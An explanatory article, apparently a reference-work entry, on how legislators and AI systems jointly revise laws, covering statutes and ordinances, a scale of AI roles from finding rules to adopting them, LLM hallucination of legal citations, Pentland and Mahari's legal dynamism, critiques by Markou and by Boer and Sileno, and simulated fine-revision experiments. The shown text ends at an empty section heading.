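# Joint revision of law by humans and AI systems

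## How laws are revised and where AI enters

In joint revision of law by humans and AI systems, software looks for faults in existing laws, estimates their effects or drafts changes, while legislators and officials still decide what becomes law. Governments and researchers are building versions of this for city codes, national regulations and parliamentary bills. The software is often a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from text and can summarise, classify and draft it.

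A legal norm is a rule with legal force that requires, forbids or permits something, wherever it appears. Normative authority is the recognised power to decide what the law will require, which is separate from writing or analysing law. For example, a legislator may vote on a bill written entirely by a clerk who has no authority over it.

### Three kinds of legal norm

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and changing it normally takes another act of the legislature. A minister or an agency makes a regulation, using power granted by a statute. In Britain this is called secondary legislation, and the statute that grants the power is called the "parent" Act. According to the Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation*, the parent Act specifies what the regulation can do, who can make it and usually the procedure for making it. Many regulations make small changes, and the UK Parliament's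 *Secondary legislation* gives the example of adjusting a figure for inflation without a new Bill.

Regulations bind people as firmly as statutes do, and the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) quotes a 1987 US appeals court ruling to that effect. To repeal a rule, a US agency must normally follow the same notice-and-comment process it uses to create one, in which it publishes the proposal, takes comments and answers them. Congress can also repeal the rule itself, reduce the agency's powers or deny it the money to enforce the rule, and a court can vacate a rule that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's authority. If Congress has required an agency to issue a rule, the agency cannot simply drop it, even if the rule seems useless. Anyone who finds a pointless regulation therefore has to read the parent statute to learn who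 can remove it.

An ordinance is a law that a city or county passes. The US Constitution does not mention local governments, so their power to make laws comes from the states. The National League of Cities describes two traditions for how states grant this power. Under Dillon's Rule, named for an Iowa judge's 1868 decisions, a city has only the powers that the state has granted, and any reasonable doubt about whether it has a power counts against it. Under home rule, the state gives cities broader power to govern themselves.

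In San Francisco, for example, an ordinance needs six of eleven votes on the Board of Supervisors at each of two meetings at least five days apart, according to the Board's *Legislation Passed*. The mayor then has ten days to sign or veto it. If the mayor does neither, the ordinance becomes law. Eight supervisors can override a veto.

### The revision loop

Keeping a norm current takes six steps: observe its effects, judge them, propose a change, authorise it, apply it and observe again. Suppose a city requires each of its 4,000 shops to file a yearly report on the flammable goods it stores, and each report takes two hours to fill in.

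1. Observe. An official checks the records and finds that the shops spend 8,000 hours a year on the reports and that nobody has opened one since 2019.
2. Judge. The waste is plain, but the remedy isn't. Perhaps the duty serves no purpose, or perhaps the fire service ought to be reading the reports and has never had access to them.
3. Propose. Someone drafts a repeal, or a version that covers only large shops, or an instruction to send the reports to the fire service.
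4. Authorise. If the duty stands in an ordinance, the city council votes. If it stands in a state regulation or statute, the council can only ask.
5. Apply. The city publishes the new text, takes down the form, tells the shops and stops fining those that don't file.
6. Observe again. A year later the official checks whether the shops really saved the time, and whether fire crews have since walked into a storeroom full of solvent that they would have known about.

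The second step is not trivial. The fact that nobody reads the report doesn't settle whether shops should stop filing it, which depends on a judgement about what the city ought to know. *Way forward*, a 2026 chapter on simplifying regulation from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, warns that cutting reporting duties makes compliance easier but also reduces what governments, citizens and investors can learn about whether a policy works.

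Some governments run nearly the full cycle of reviewing rules, changing them and checking the results. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation decides what a review will cover, gathers evidence, tests options such as keeping or repealing the rule, and sends recommendations to Cabinet. After Cabinet decides, the ministry tracks the changes and checks whether they delivered benefits. The rules it has reviewed this way include those for hairdressers and barbers.

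### Older devices for keeping law current

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and every law expires after 19 years. He reasoned in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use the world but may not bind those who come after. He worked out how long a generation lasts from the mortality table of the French naturalist Buffon. He calculated that in a society with 23,994 births a year, half of the people aged 21 or over at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He called enforcing a constitution or law beyond that term "an act of force, and not of right".

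He anticipated the reply that the living can always repeal a law they dislike, and answered that "the power of repeal is not an equivalent." Repeal requires people to act, but the people cannot assemble themselves, factions capture the public councils, and bribery corrupts them. A law with a time limit expires without anyone having to overcome these obstacles.

Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, replied that if obstacles to legislation make repeal unreliable, they make renewal unreliable too. Most property rights rest on ordinary laws, which would lapse whenever a legislature failed to renew them in time. He expected property values to fall, violent struggles to break out as each deadline approached, and the shrewd to gain an advantage over everyone else. He preferred to infer tacit assent to a law wherever no one explicitly dissented.

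Madison and Jefferson both assumed that legislatures often fail to act. They disagreed about whether a law should stay in force or lapse by default when that happens. Madison seems to be right about property law, and Jefferson about the shop report, where a lapse would do little harm.

The modern sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless someone renews it, applies Jefferson's idea to selected laws. The OECD's *Reviewing the Stock of Regulation* recommends sunset requirements as a "failsafe" for subordinate regulation, where Madison's worry about property applies least.

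Retrospective review is the re-examination of rules already in force to decide whether to keep, amend or repeal them. A rule stays in force while it is under review. Under the same OECD principles, a review should determine whether there is still a valid reason for the rule, whether it achieves its objectives, whether it imposes unnecessary costs, and whether another instrument would do better. Some countries require a review under certain conditions. Germany, for example, requires an evaluation when a proposal creates more than €1 million a year in compliance costs.

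Practice lags well behind. In the OECD's 2024 survey, the average country scored 1.34 out of 4 for its reviews of primary laws, up from 0.89 in 2014. Only 7 of 38 countries required periodic review of all primary laws, and 14 had no requirement at all. The scores measure rules and procedures, so they may overrate a country that reviews laws as a formality and ignores the findings. Reviews take a lot of resources, which explains much of the lag. Reviewers have to collect data, consult the people affected and work out recommendations, and *Way forward* acknowledges that governments lack the capacity to do this for every regulation.

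Pilot schemes test a rule on a small scale before it is adopted more widely. The OECD's *Regulatory experimentation* recommends them as a way for governments to learn. In a 2022 essay that starts from Jefferson's letter, the computational-law researchers Pentland and Mahari suggest testing proposed laws in representative samples of consenting communities. This is part of their wider proposal, legal dynamism, under which laws would state their own goals and measures of success. A pilot lets governments compare places with the rule to places without it, a comparison that a review years later has to reconstruct. Consent complicates the comparison, though, because towns that volunteer for a rule probably differ from towns that refuse it.

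### Five roles for an AI system

AI could make the first three steps of the loop much faster. Software can search a whole code for filing duties in the time an official needs to read one chapter, and can also draft the repeals. Authorising doesn't speed up in the same way, because a council of eleven has no more time than before.

The scale below orders AI roles by how much of the loop the software takes over. It is meant for comparing the cases and is not an official classification.

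| Rung | What the AI system does | In the shop example | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding rules | Searches legal text for norms of a given kind | Lists every filing duty in the city code | Which findings matter, and every later step |
| 2. Analysing effects | Estimates what a norm costs and achieves | Compares the hours shops spend with the use anyone makes of the reports | Whether the evidence is sound and what to do about it |
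| 3. Drafting changes | Writes the amending text | Writes the repeal | Whether to accept, alter or reject the text |
| 4. Setting values within limits that people fix | Moves a number inside a range | Moves the filing interval between one and five years as use of the reports changes | The goal, the measure and the range, all in advance |
| 5. Adopting rules alone | Puts a norm into force | Abolishes the duty | Whether to grant this power, and whether to take it back |

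Officials can truthfully say that "humans decide" on every rung, so a listener learns little from the phrase. On the first rung, people make every choice about what the law should require, and the software influences the result mostly through what it misses, because a council will not debate a duty that never appeared on the list. On the second, people may base their choices on an estimate they cannot reproduce.

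The third rung depends on human approval, the step at which an authorised person accepts, alters or rejects what an AI system proposes. Approving a one-page repeal after reading it differs from approving hundreds of pages in one vote, though both appear in the minutes as a vote. Even a first-rung search can lead to a vote on hundreds of pages. San Francisco's city attorney's office used AI to identify redundancies in the city code, and a 362-page ordinance followed. Mission Local (2026), a local news outlet, reported that several supervisors and the board's clerk objected that the proposal was so broad that they did not understand what it changed. It also reported that the board postponed the vote for two weeks and then passed the ordinance 7 to 4. Reviewers may also tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough themselves, which psychologists call automation bias.

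What happens by default also matters. If an AI-drafted repeal takes effect unless someone objects within ten days, as a San Francisco ordinance does unless the mayor vetoes it, a busy reviewer approves the repeal by doing nothing. If the repeal needs a signature, doing nothing leaves the old law in place.

On the fourth rung, no one approves the individual change. This resembles delegated legislation, in which a legislature sets the limits and someone else fills in the figures, and defenders can fairly point out that parliaments have long worked this way. But critics already complain, as the Congressional Research Service notes, that the officials who write regulations are less directly accountable to voters than legislators are. Software can't be held accountable at all, so full responsibility falls on whoever chose the range and the measure.

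At the fifth rung, people may have made their decision years earlier. They could still withdraw the power, but they would face the obstacles to repeal that Jefferson listed.

### How a language model writes legal text

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, a program runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it assigns higher probability to the token that comes next. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The program then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Legal drafting suits this procedure because it is formulaic. After "a person who fails to comply with subsection (b)", only a few continuations are likely. The procedure does not check that subsection (b) exists unless developers attach a search tool or a database.

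This is how a model comes to cite law that does not exist. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace them to ordinary statistics. They compare writing with an easier task, in which a model sees a statement and only has to classify it as valid or not. Roughly,

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying,

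provided that false answers far outnumber true ones and that the model's probabilities are reasonably well calibrated. Where the facts follow a pattern, as in spelling, a model classifies well and the bound is low. Birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the result predicts that a model fresh from this first stage of training will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

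Section numbers are arbitrary, so a model cannot deduce that a storage report belongs to section 1207 rather than section 1270. An obscure ordinance may appear in the training text once or never, while the form of a citation appears there millions of times. A model will therefore probably learn what citations look like long before it learns which ones are real, and will probably do worst on the little-read local rules that a clean-up of the code is meant to find.

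Later training reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them, and Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore averages a tenth of a point, while "I don't know" always gets zero, so developers who tune a model for high scores also train it to guess.

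Researchers disagree about how far better training could reduce hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can be free of hallucination on all inputs, but Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which always answers "I don't know" makes no false claims. The disagreement seems to be mostly about definitions, since Xu and colleagues count any departure from the true answer as a hallucination, including a refusal. Kalai and colleagues' definition is more useful for legal work because a missing citation does far less harm than an invented section.

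A reviewer can't rely on tone to spot what a model has invented. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of the wrong answers in its tests carried no hedge. A hedge is a useful warning, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40.2% of the time. When a question left out something essential, the models sometimes asked for clarification, but when they tried to answer, they first noted the gap or stated an assumption in only 27 of 471 cases. These were not legal questions, and the error rates would differ for a model with access to the statutes. Still, a question about "the filing duty" that names no city or year has the same kind of gap, and a model might answer it from the wrong code.

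Giving the model the current text of the law helps because it can then copy a section number instead of producing one from memory. Models can still contradict the text in front of them, however. Several that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2025 miscounted the letters in a word that the question itself contained. A program can easily check whether a cited section exists, but someone who has read the section must judge whether the draft relies on a correct reading of it.

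## A rule that changes with measured results

Legal dynamism, which Pentland and Mahari proposed in 2022, is a design for laws on the fourth rung of the scale, where software adjusts a number within a fixed range. Their example starts with an ordinary speed limit of 80 km/h. The dynamic version sets an objective (fewer accidents on this highway), two measures (accidents per day and average journey time) and a range (70 to 100 km/h). The limit then goes up on straight stretches or when the road is quiet, and comes down on bends.

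Road signs that respond to traffic are not very new. The number on such a sign can change every hour under a formula that stays the same for decades. Under legal dynamism, the formula also changes as accident records show how well it has worked. The law then includes a process for revising itself, most of which can run without a vote.

### The five components

Pentland and Mahari want the making of a dynamic law to begin with a democratic debate over its goals and how much weight each should have. They expect people to reopen that debate once the law is in effect. For instance, anti-money-laundering rules are meant to catch criminals, but they can also create barriers for minority communities that depend on remittances, the money migrants send home. A legislature that learns of this can add reducing those barriers to the law's goals.

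Each goal needs a measure, preferably one that is cheap and available in real time. The choice of measure also needs public support, because an average can hide the people who matter most. A country could report that 95% of its people have access to banking even if the other 5% are an entire minority group with none.

Testing comes before launch, and as examples Pentland and Mahari point to the randomised trials of social programmes by the economists Duflo, Banerjee and Kremer, and to the Uniform Law Commission, a US nonprofit that drafts model codes. State legislatures adopt the codes with their own changes, which creates what they call a natural experiment. Because the states choose their own changes, differences in results may come from differences between the states rather than between the rules. A pilot in towns that volunteer has the same weakness, but a randomised trial avoids it.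 A speed limit would be easy to randomise, because the highway authority could draw lots each week to decide which stretches get which limit. Other researchers have tested rule-setting algorithms in simulation, where no real driver is at risk.

The design must also be adaptable, so Pentland and Mahari want complex rules built from modules. Officials can then trace a fault to one part and repair it without disturbing the rest. If accidents cluster on wet bends, for example, they can change the formula for wet bends and keep the one for straight roads. Pentland and Mahari also want broad agreement on how much a rule may change, because people need some stability from the law.

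Auditing continues for as long as the law is in force. It needs people willing to supply the data, and its findings must reach a body with the power to change the rule. The audit methods will need revising too, especially where wrongdoers are trying to avoid detection.

### The weight that decides the limit

The sample speed law aims to reduce accidents, but one of its two measures is journey time, and it doesn't state how much extra journey time is acceptable to prevent an accident. If only accidents counted, and slower traffic is safer, the software would set the limit at 70 and leave it there.

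Some invented figures show how much depends on this. A road is 40 km long. With a limit of 80 km/h it has 2.0 accidents a day and the trip takes 30 minutes. With a limit of 100 km/h it has 2.6 accidents and the trip takes 24 minutes. The software picks the limit with the lower score, where

score = w × accidents per day + minutes per trip.

Here w, the weight on accidents, is the number of minutes the legislature would add to every trip to prevent one accident a day.

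| w | Score at 80 km/h | Score at 100 km/h | Limit the software picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 37 | 100 km/h |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | Tie |
| 20 | 70 | 76 | 80 km/h |

The two scores are equal when 2.0w + 30 = 2.6w + 24, which gives w = 10. The accident data are the same in every row of the table. A minister who wants the faster road can get it by having w set at 9, without changing the data or the algorithm. Whoever sets w therefore makes the political choice, since the remaining steps only calculate the result.

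The weight matters just as much when there are more speeds to choose from. Suppose each extra km/h adds 0.03 accidents a day. The best limit is then √(80,000/w), or about 89 km/h when w is 10. Any w of 8 or less gives 100 km/h, and any w above about 16 gives 70. Roughly doubling the weight therefore moves the limit from the top of its legal range to the bottom. A legislature that debates the range but leaves w to the engineers has delegated most of the decision.

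Even a published w can mislead, because it is measured in minutes per trip. On a road with 10,000 trips a day, a w of 10 equates one accident with about 1,670 hours of drivers' time, but on a road with 1,000 trips, it equates one accident with only 167 hours. A legislature that sets a single w for every road therefore values an accident on the quiet road at a tenth as much as one on the busy road, perhaps without realizing it.

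The evidence also takes time to collect, because accident counts vary by chance. If accidents happen independently of one another, the authority would need about 50 days at each limit before the gap between 2.0 and 2.6 reached twice its standard error, a common rough test for telling a real difference from luck. If one accident in fifty is fatal at either limit, and the authority cares mainly about deaths, the same test would take about seven years at each limit, by which time the cars and the traffic will have changed. The preference for measures available in real time therefore favours tracking frequent, minor harms over the rare ones that may have prompted the law.

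### Reporting suspicious payments

Pentland and Mahari's longer example is the duty to report payments that may be connected with crime. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards on money laundering, recommends that banks report any transaction they suspect. The US Bank Secrecy Act requires reports of transactions over $5,000 that appear illegal or don't fit the customer's usual behaviour. Both duties are vague. Banks report far too much because they risk a penalty for reporting too little, while the regulator has to read the unnecessary reports.

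Pentland and Mahari call this an open-ended law and distinguish it from a dynamic one. Under an open-ended law, each bank works out the details and is punished later if it got them wrong. A dynamic law would publish a main goal of reporting every transaction connected with crime, and secondary goals such as low cost, few needless reports and no bias against particular groups. Auditors would check the results, and someone would then change the reporting rule for all the banks at once.

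Success is much harder to measure here than on a road because, unlike a crash, a criminal payment that nobody reports leaves no sign that the system has failed. Pentland and Mahari suggest feeding the system test cases to see whether it flags them. When police break up a criminal organisation, its past transactions also show what the rule would have caught.

In *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, Cuéllar and Huq imagine a statute that defines the bank's duty as a Bayesian updating function, a formula for revising a probability as evidence comes in. In an invented case, one customer in 1,000 launders money, and a certain pattern of transfers is 50 times more common among launderers than among everyone else. A customer who shows the pattern then has a just under 5% chance of being a launderer. The bank reports her if the statute sets the threshold at 4%, but not if it sets it at 6%. The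 threshold plays the same role as w on the road, since it determines how many innocent customers the legislature will put under suspicion to catch one guilty one.

Pentland and Mahari also write that the body adjusting the rule need not be a regulator and could be a consortium of financial institutions. That seems a serious weakness, because the banks would be revising their own duties using data that they largely supply, and they would gain normative authority without anyone having voted to give it to them.

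Cryptocurrencies appeal to the two authors as a testbed because a new rule can take effect automatically through smart contracts, which are programs that run on a shared ledger and carry out transactions by themselves. Boer and Sileno (2018), in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, see a danger in this. They argue that smart contracts merge the rule with its execution, so users can't understand the result and nobody has a built-in way to reinterpret the rule when a case arises that its designers didn't foresee. The current version of their chapter dates from 2026 and covers recent AI systems.

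### Self-driving laws and microdirectives

The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett had gone further some years earlier, in *Self-Driving Laws* (2016) and *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017). Lawyers usually distinguish a rule, such as "no faster than 80", from a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care". Drivers know in advance what a rule requires, but it fits some situations badly. A standard fits every situation, but drivers may not learn what it required of them until a judge decides. Casey and Niblett predicted that software would make prediction so easy that lawmakers would no longer need to choose between the two. The legislature would state an objective, and software would work out which conduct best serves it in each situation and send the person a plain instruction. They called this instruction a microdirective. A driver on a wet road at dusk might see a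 speed limit of 74 on her dashboard, while the driver behind her, whose brakes are better, sees 81.

A dynamic speed limit applies to everyone on the same stretch of road at the same time, whereas a microdirective can differ from one person to the next. Casey and Niblett rely mainly on predicting the right answer in each case, while Pentland and Mahari rely mainly on measuring what the rule did and correcting it. The most important difference for authority is that Pentland and Mahari want people to agree in advance on how far the limit can move. Casey and Niblett's legislature mostly supplies the objective, so self-driving laws in their full form come close to the fifth rung, where software adopts rules alone. The schemes overlap in practice, since a speed limit sign that responds to rain is already a kind of microdirective for a group of drivers.

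Mahari and Pentland have both continued to work on the subject since their 2022 essay. *Toward the computational transformation of legal theory and practice* (2025), Mahari's doctoral thesis at MIT, explored adaptive regulation as a way to keep law in step with new technology. Pentland gave the twenty-minute closing keynote, *Dynamic law for AI* (2026), at a conference at Stanford in April 2026. The programme gives only the talk's title, so the 2022 essay is still the version of the idea to test.

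*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) challenges the belief that rapid technological change demands equally rapid lawmaking. According to the article, people have reflexively called for new statutes and agencies since the printing press, and the intuition behind those calls is often wrong. This argument is stronger against new statutes than against changing a number in an existing one. Before making any law dynamic, though, it is still worth asking whether the old version was failing because it was slow to change.

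### When people respond to the measure

A measure that tracks a goal well may stop doing so once people have a reason to improve the measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law. *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026), a working paper from Cambridge's Centre for Business Research, applies the point to law. It draws on sociological studies of audit and measurement, which found that organisations learn to manage the indicator instead of the activity behind it.

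The suspicious-payments scheme is exposed to this. One of the simpler measures that Pentland and Mahari suggest is the fraction of reports that lead to the identification of criminal behaviour. Suppose a bank has 100 launderers among its customers. It sends 1,000 reports, of which 50 identify a launderer, for a success rate of 5%. Once the regulator starts judging it on that rate, the bank sends only its 100 surest reports, and 30 of them succeed. The rate has risen sixfold and the bank has caught 20 fewer criminals. (These figures are invented too.)

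Something similar can happen even if no driver cheats. The sample objective covers only accidents "on this highway". If the limit falls to 70, some drivers will take a parallel road through the villages, where accidents don't count toward the score. The highway will then look safer, even though the district as a whole may have become more dangerous.

Pentland and Mahari anticipate part of this, describing the choice of the right measures as an ongoing task and expecting auditors to keep changing their methods because criminals hide. Testing the rule against a captured organisation's records is a good check, since a bank can't know which of its customers the police will arrest next, but it covers only the kinds of criminal that police catch. The check also works because the evidence comes from outside the banks. Where the people under the rule supply all the data, new measures will probably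 fail in the same way as the old ones, after a delay.

### Harms that nobody counts

Software that sets a speed limit to minimise accidents and travel time ignores everything else, such as noise that keeps a village awake when the limit is 100 km/h. Nobody measures the noise under an ordinary limit either, but the councillors who set the limit can hear about it at a meeting and change their minds, whereas a formula with only those two inputs can't take complaints into account.

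*The Un-Modeled World* (2025), from the MIT Computational Law Report, accepts that models will always miss some things and warns that outdated models in particular cause errors. It concludes that if some facts stay unknown, a law can't get all its legitimacy from evidence, and some has to come from agreement among people. The essay doesn't recommend building fewer models, and its position is compatible with legal dynamism as long as no one treats a good score as enough to prove that a law is good.

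Boer and Sileno argue that a legal norm works well when people follow it where it is useful and break it where something more important is at stake. Most people would want a driver to break the speed limit and do 110 to get a bleeding passenger to hospital, but an average compliance rate counts this as a failure. Boer and Sileno conclude that total compliance figures mean nothing until someone has specified the setting in which the norm is supposed to apply. A human judge can recognise such an exception afterwards, even if nobody listed it beforehand.

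### Knowing the rule in advance

Pentland and Mahari concede that constantly changing speed limits would confuse drivers. They reply that law will increasingly govern computer systems, which can read an update as soon as it appears. This reply works for a trading program or a self-driving car, but less well for the company that owns the program and has to decide in January whether a product will still be lawful in June.

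Casey and Niblett have a better reply, at least for the moment of acting. A driver who sees "74" on her dashboard knows exactly what the law requires, which she doesn't under a duty to drive with reasonable care. But because the limit can change, she no longer knows what it will be next week.

A fixed range gives her back some of what she loses. Under the sample law, anyone who keeps to 70 km/h is within the limit whatever the software does, and can ignore the signs if they accept a slower trip. The bank has no equivalent safe choice, such as reporting everything, because the scheme is partly meant to reduce needless reports. A range therefore protects people best when one end of it is a safe choice for them, and a legislature could check for this before making a rule dynamic.

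A changing speed limit is also harder to prove in court. If a camera records a car doing 92 at 2:07, the court needs to know what the limit was at that moment and whether the sign was showing it. This is rarely disputed when the limit is fixed, but when it changes, the authority needs a reliable log and the driver needs a way to challenge that log.

### Revision through disputed cases

Courts have long changed law another way, by responding to complaints. Boer and Sileno write that engineering mostly judges a system by its average performance on expected cases, while law is organised around "the case in which someone complains". Institutions exist partly to handle what nobody could foresee at the design stage. Anyone who wants to automate a legal function therefore has to explain what happens when a person contests the result, and how the complaint reaches someone with the power to revise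 that result.

If the limit drops from 100 to 70 while a driver is between two signs, a camera may fine her for doing 95. Hers is one of thousands of uneventful trips in the accident data, so it won't prompt an update to the formula. But she can appeal. A court may hold that drivers can't be fined for exceeding a new limit until they have passed a sign showing it. If a higher court agrees, that holding protects every driver unless a later court overrules it.

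One case can force a reconsideration because lawyers treat a precedent as a reason, which can defeat earlier reasons. Statistical models instead weigh new evidence against old. Markou quotes Binns as saying that in machine learning "fresh data adds to, but does not overrule the model globally". Markou and his colleague Simon Deakin add that courts do more than correct errors. Applying an old precedent to facts that nobody foresaw may change what the precedent means, and Deakin and Markou think machine learning can't reproduce this. That claim may not hold for long, since LLMs can already draft plausible arguments from old precedents to new facts. The driver can force a reconsideration whether or not the claim is true.

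Litigation also misses harms that are too small for anyone to sue over. If an over-cautious speed limit delays 10,000 drivers by six minutes each per day, they lose 1,000 hours a day between them, but none of them will sue. Nor will shops that each spend two hours a year on a report nobody reads. Markou grants that legal systems are slow, expensive and unevenly accessible. But a legislature that adopted legal dynamism and weakened the right of appeal to make room for it would detect small, widespread harms while missing severe harms to individuals, which litigation reveals when the person harmed can afford to complain.

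Boer and Sileno suggest building recourse, appeal and overruling into automated systems, so that a detected failure triggers a review, changes who has to prove what, and can lead to a revised policy. They call for "constructive frictions", points at which people can question a decision, inspect the evidence and transfer authority. They also defend the separation of powers on engineering grounds, because an actor that both gives orders and interprets the rules can interpret them to suit its orders. The consortium of banks that reports payments, interprets the results and rewrites the reporting rule looks like a clear example. This is a design argument, and they don't report a trial of such a system.

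### Steering in place of judgement

Markou goes beyond these practical faults and argues that a legal order run by continuous adjustment would no longer be law. He is criticizing *The Legal Singularity* (2023), in which Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie foresee a legal order that can answer practically any legal question instantly and justly. He doesn't discuss Pentland and Mahari, so it is unclear how far his argument applies to them.

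He builds on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who distinguished cognitive expectations, which people revise when events contradict them, from normative expectations, which people keep. Someone who expects a dry day and gets wet revises a cognitive expectation. After a theft, people keep the normative expectation that others won't steal, so they call the theft a wrong and deal with the thief. Law can hold its norms steady in this way and still revise them because its procedures take time. Hearings, reasons and appeals delay the response to an event, and people use that time to argue.

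Under continuous steering, detection triggers a response almost at once, and the system updates its norms as data arrive, the way a forecaster updates a forecast. Luhmann used the word autopoiesis for a system that reproduces itself out of its own operations, as law does when each decision builds on earlier ones. Markou's "engineered autopoiesis" is a system that keeps the vocabulary of rules and reasons but runs on measurement and control. Officials still exercise discretion when they choose what to measure and where to set a threshold, but courts have trouble reviewing those choices. Once an agency has built its work around a particular system, changing the rule requires procuring replacement software rather than making a legal argument.

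This argument is weaker for the dynamic speed limit. The duty not to exceed the posted limit stays normative, since a driver who breaks it is fined and the limit doesn't change to accommodate her. Only the figure changes, and legislatures have always changed figures in response to results. The argument is stronger if the software learns from violations. Suppose most drivers do 95 in an 80 zone, accidents don't rise, and the algorithm raises the limit to 95. Drivers have then changed the rule by breaking it in large numbers. Some people would call that sensible, but it is the change Markou describes, and nobody debated it. The argument is strongest for automatic payment rules, where one program could detect a transaction, classify it and block it before anyone could object.

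The claim that such a system is "no longer law" depends on accepting Luhmann's account of what law is. Markou allows that someone might agree that it is no longer law and still prefer the faster system, in which case the dispute would be about whether people want legality in his sense. His remedies are useful even if one rejects the theory. He would require a review window between detection and enforcement, and would have separate bodies handle detection, decision and enforcement. A different system would review appeals against automated decisions, because running the same model again is "a loop". The public would also have a say over measures and thresholds, because choosing them is a way of making law. In the road example, w would go before the legislature.

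### How far the safeguards go

The range is the defenders' strongest reply because it holds even if the software is badly wrong. On the invented road, with its straight-line relation between speed and accidents, the daily count stays between 1.7 and 2.6 anywhere in the range, so a faulty algorithm can cause at most 0.9 more accidents a day than a perfect one. But on an icy night the right limit might be 50, which the range prevents the software from setting. A wider range would help on that night but would also give the software more of the decision, so a legislature can't choose the width on technical grounds alone.

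Modular rules help officials find a fault only if the rules' effects stay inside the module, which they often won't. The highway limit pushes traffic into the villages, and the money-laundering rule keeps migrants out of banks, but other parts of the law cover roads and access to banking. This problem grows with the amount of law involved, and the United Arab Emirates plans to model its whole body of law this way.

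The remaining reply is that people can always change the goals. Pentland and Mahari say this explicitly of the goals, the measures and the audits, but they don't supply a procedure, and they list the safeguards needed for fair dynamic rulemaking among their open questions. The procedure matters because a dynamic law removes one of the usual prompts for revision. People eventually complain to the council about an outdated fixed limit, but a dynamic limit keeps adjusting and rarely looks outdated, so its weight w can go unexamined for decades. Jefferson's remedy would fit here better than it fits property law. A legislature could let the software keep adjusting the limit but make w expire every few years, with the road returning to a fixed 80 km/h unless the members vote on a new weight.

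## Experiments in which a machine designs the rule

Computer scientists have run the whole revision loop in traffic simulators, where software changes a fine, counts the results and changes it again. AI researchers have done much the same with tax schedules and small investment games. No legislature votes on the changes, so the software works on the fourth or fifth rung of the scale, but its rules apply only to simulated people or volunteers in a game. People, usually the researchers, always set the objective.

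### Fines on a ring road

Most of the traffic work concerns multi-agent systems, in which many independent programs, called agents, share one environment. Each simulated car is an agent. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) describes a speed limit that defeats its own purpose. Cars on a 10 km road must stay below 15 km/h or pay €10,000. The designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road, but a car that obeys the limit takes over 40.

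The designer can relax the norm to forbid less, for instance by raising the limit to 20 km/h or applying it only in heavy traffic. In other cases, the designer might strengthen a norm to forbid more, or replace it with one that forbids different things. The three researchers say that cutting the fine to €5 would also work, because more drivers would then break the limit. That may be fine for software agents, but it would be perverse as law, since only the drivers who broke the limit would arrive on time.

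*Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (2019) automates the choice of fine with a four-step algorithm. In its scenario, cars circle a two-lane ring road, and an imagined city council wants short trips and few halted cars. A period meets the first goal if the average trip takes less than 2.5 times as long as it would on an empty road, and the second if fewer than 10% of cars are standing still.

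1. Monitor. The software records whether cars obeyed the limit and whether the council got what it wanted. It keeps separate records for light and heavy traffic, with and without an obstacle on the road.
2. Learn. A Bayesian network, which is a model of how the probability of one event depends on others, estimates how often the objectives succeed when cars obey and when they don't.
3. Alter. If success is too rare, the software calculates how far violations need to rise or fall, and picks the fine that should come closest to producing that change.
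4. Repeat. The software enforces the new fine and goes back to monitoring.

The third step relies on knowing what drivers will pay. The study has one cautious type of driver, who always obeys the limit, and three fast types, labelled rich, middle-class and poor, who will pay up to 2, 1 and 0 units respectively to break it.

| Fine | Who has a reason to break the limit | Share of cars, four types in equal numbers | Share of cars, 75% cautious |
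|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rich, middle-class and poor | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | Rich and middle-class | 50% | 16.7% |
| 2 | Rich | 25% | 8.3% |
| 3 | Nobody | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the objectives are met 80% of the time when cars obey the limit and 40% when they don't (invented figures), and half the cars are breaking it. The success rate is then 60%. To raise it to 70%, violations have to fall to 25%, so with equal numbers of each type, the software raises the fine from 1 to 2.

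Four possible fines in each of four traffic conditions give 256 combinations. Across six scenarios, this method took an average of 4.98 steps to find an acceptable combination. A simpler version, which learned only whether violations should go up or down, took 14.73. Three methods that did not use the evidence about obedience took between 31 and 209. If a real city needed a year to enforce a new fine and measure its effect, this method would take roughly five years and those three would take at least three decades. But the researchers decided what counted as acceptable in each scenario after trying all 256 combinations, which no city could do.

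In one scenario, the software favoured richer drivers, though nobody had programmed it to. The speed limit was very low, about 11 km/h, three quarters of the drivers were cautious, and only 10 of the 256 combinations were good enough. In light traffic with an obstacle, all 10 had between 9% and 17% of cars breaking the limit. A fine of 2 is too high for that, because at most 8.3% of cars will pay it. A fine of 1 is low enough, and rich and middle-class drivers then speed while poor drivers obey. A few cars had to go faster, and the software could select them only by their willingness to pay. A council would not see this from the success rate alone.

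Raising the limit slightly would probably be fairer. In *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), the same researchers extend the method to several norms at once. They acknowledge that changing the fine is sometimes not enough and that a norm can do harm even when everyone obeys it. They assume an accurate estimate of each agent's preferences, which no traffic police force has.

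### Rewriting the limit from driving records

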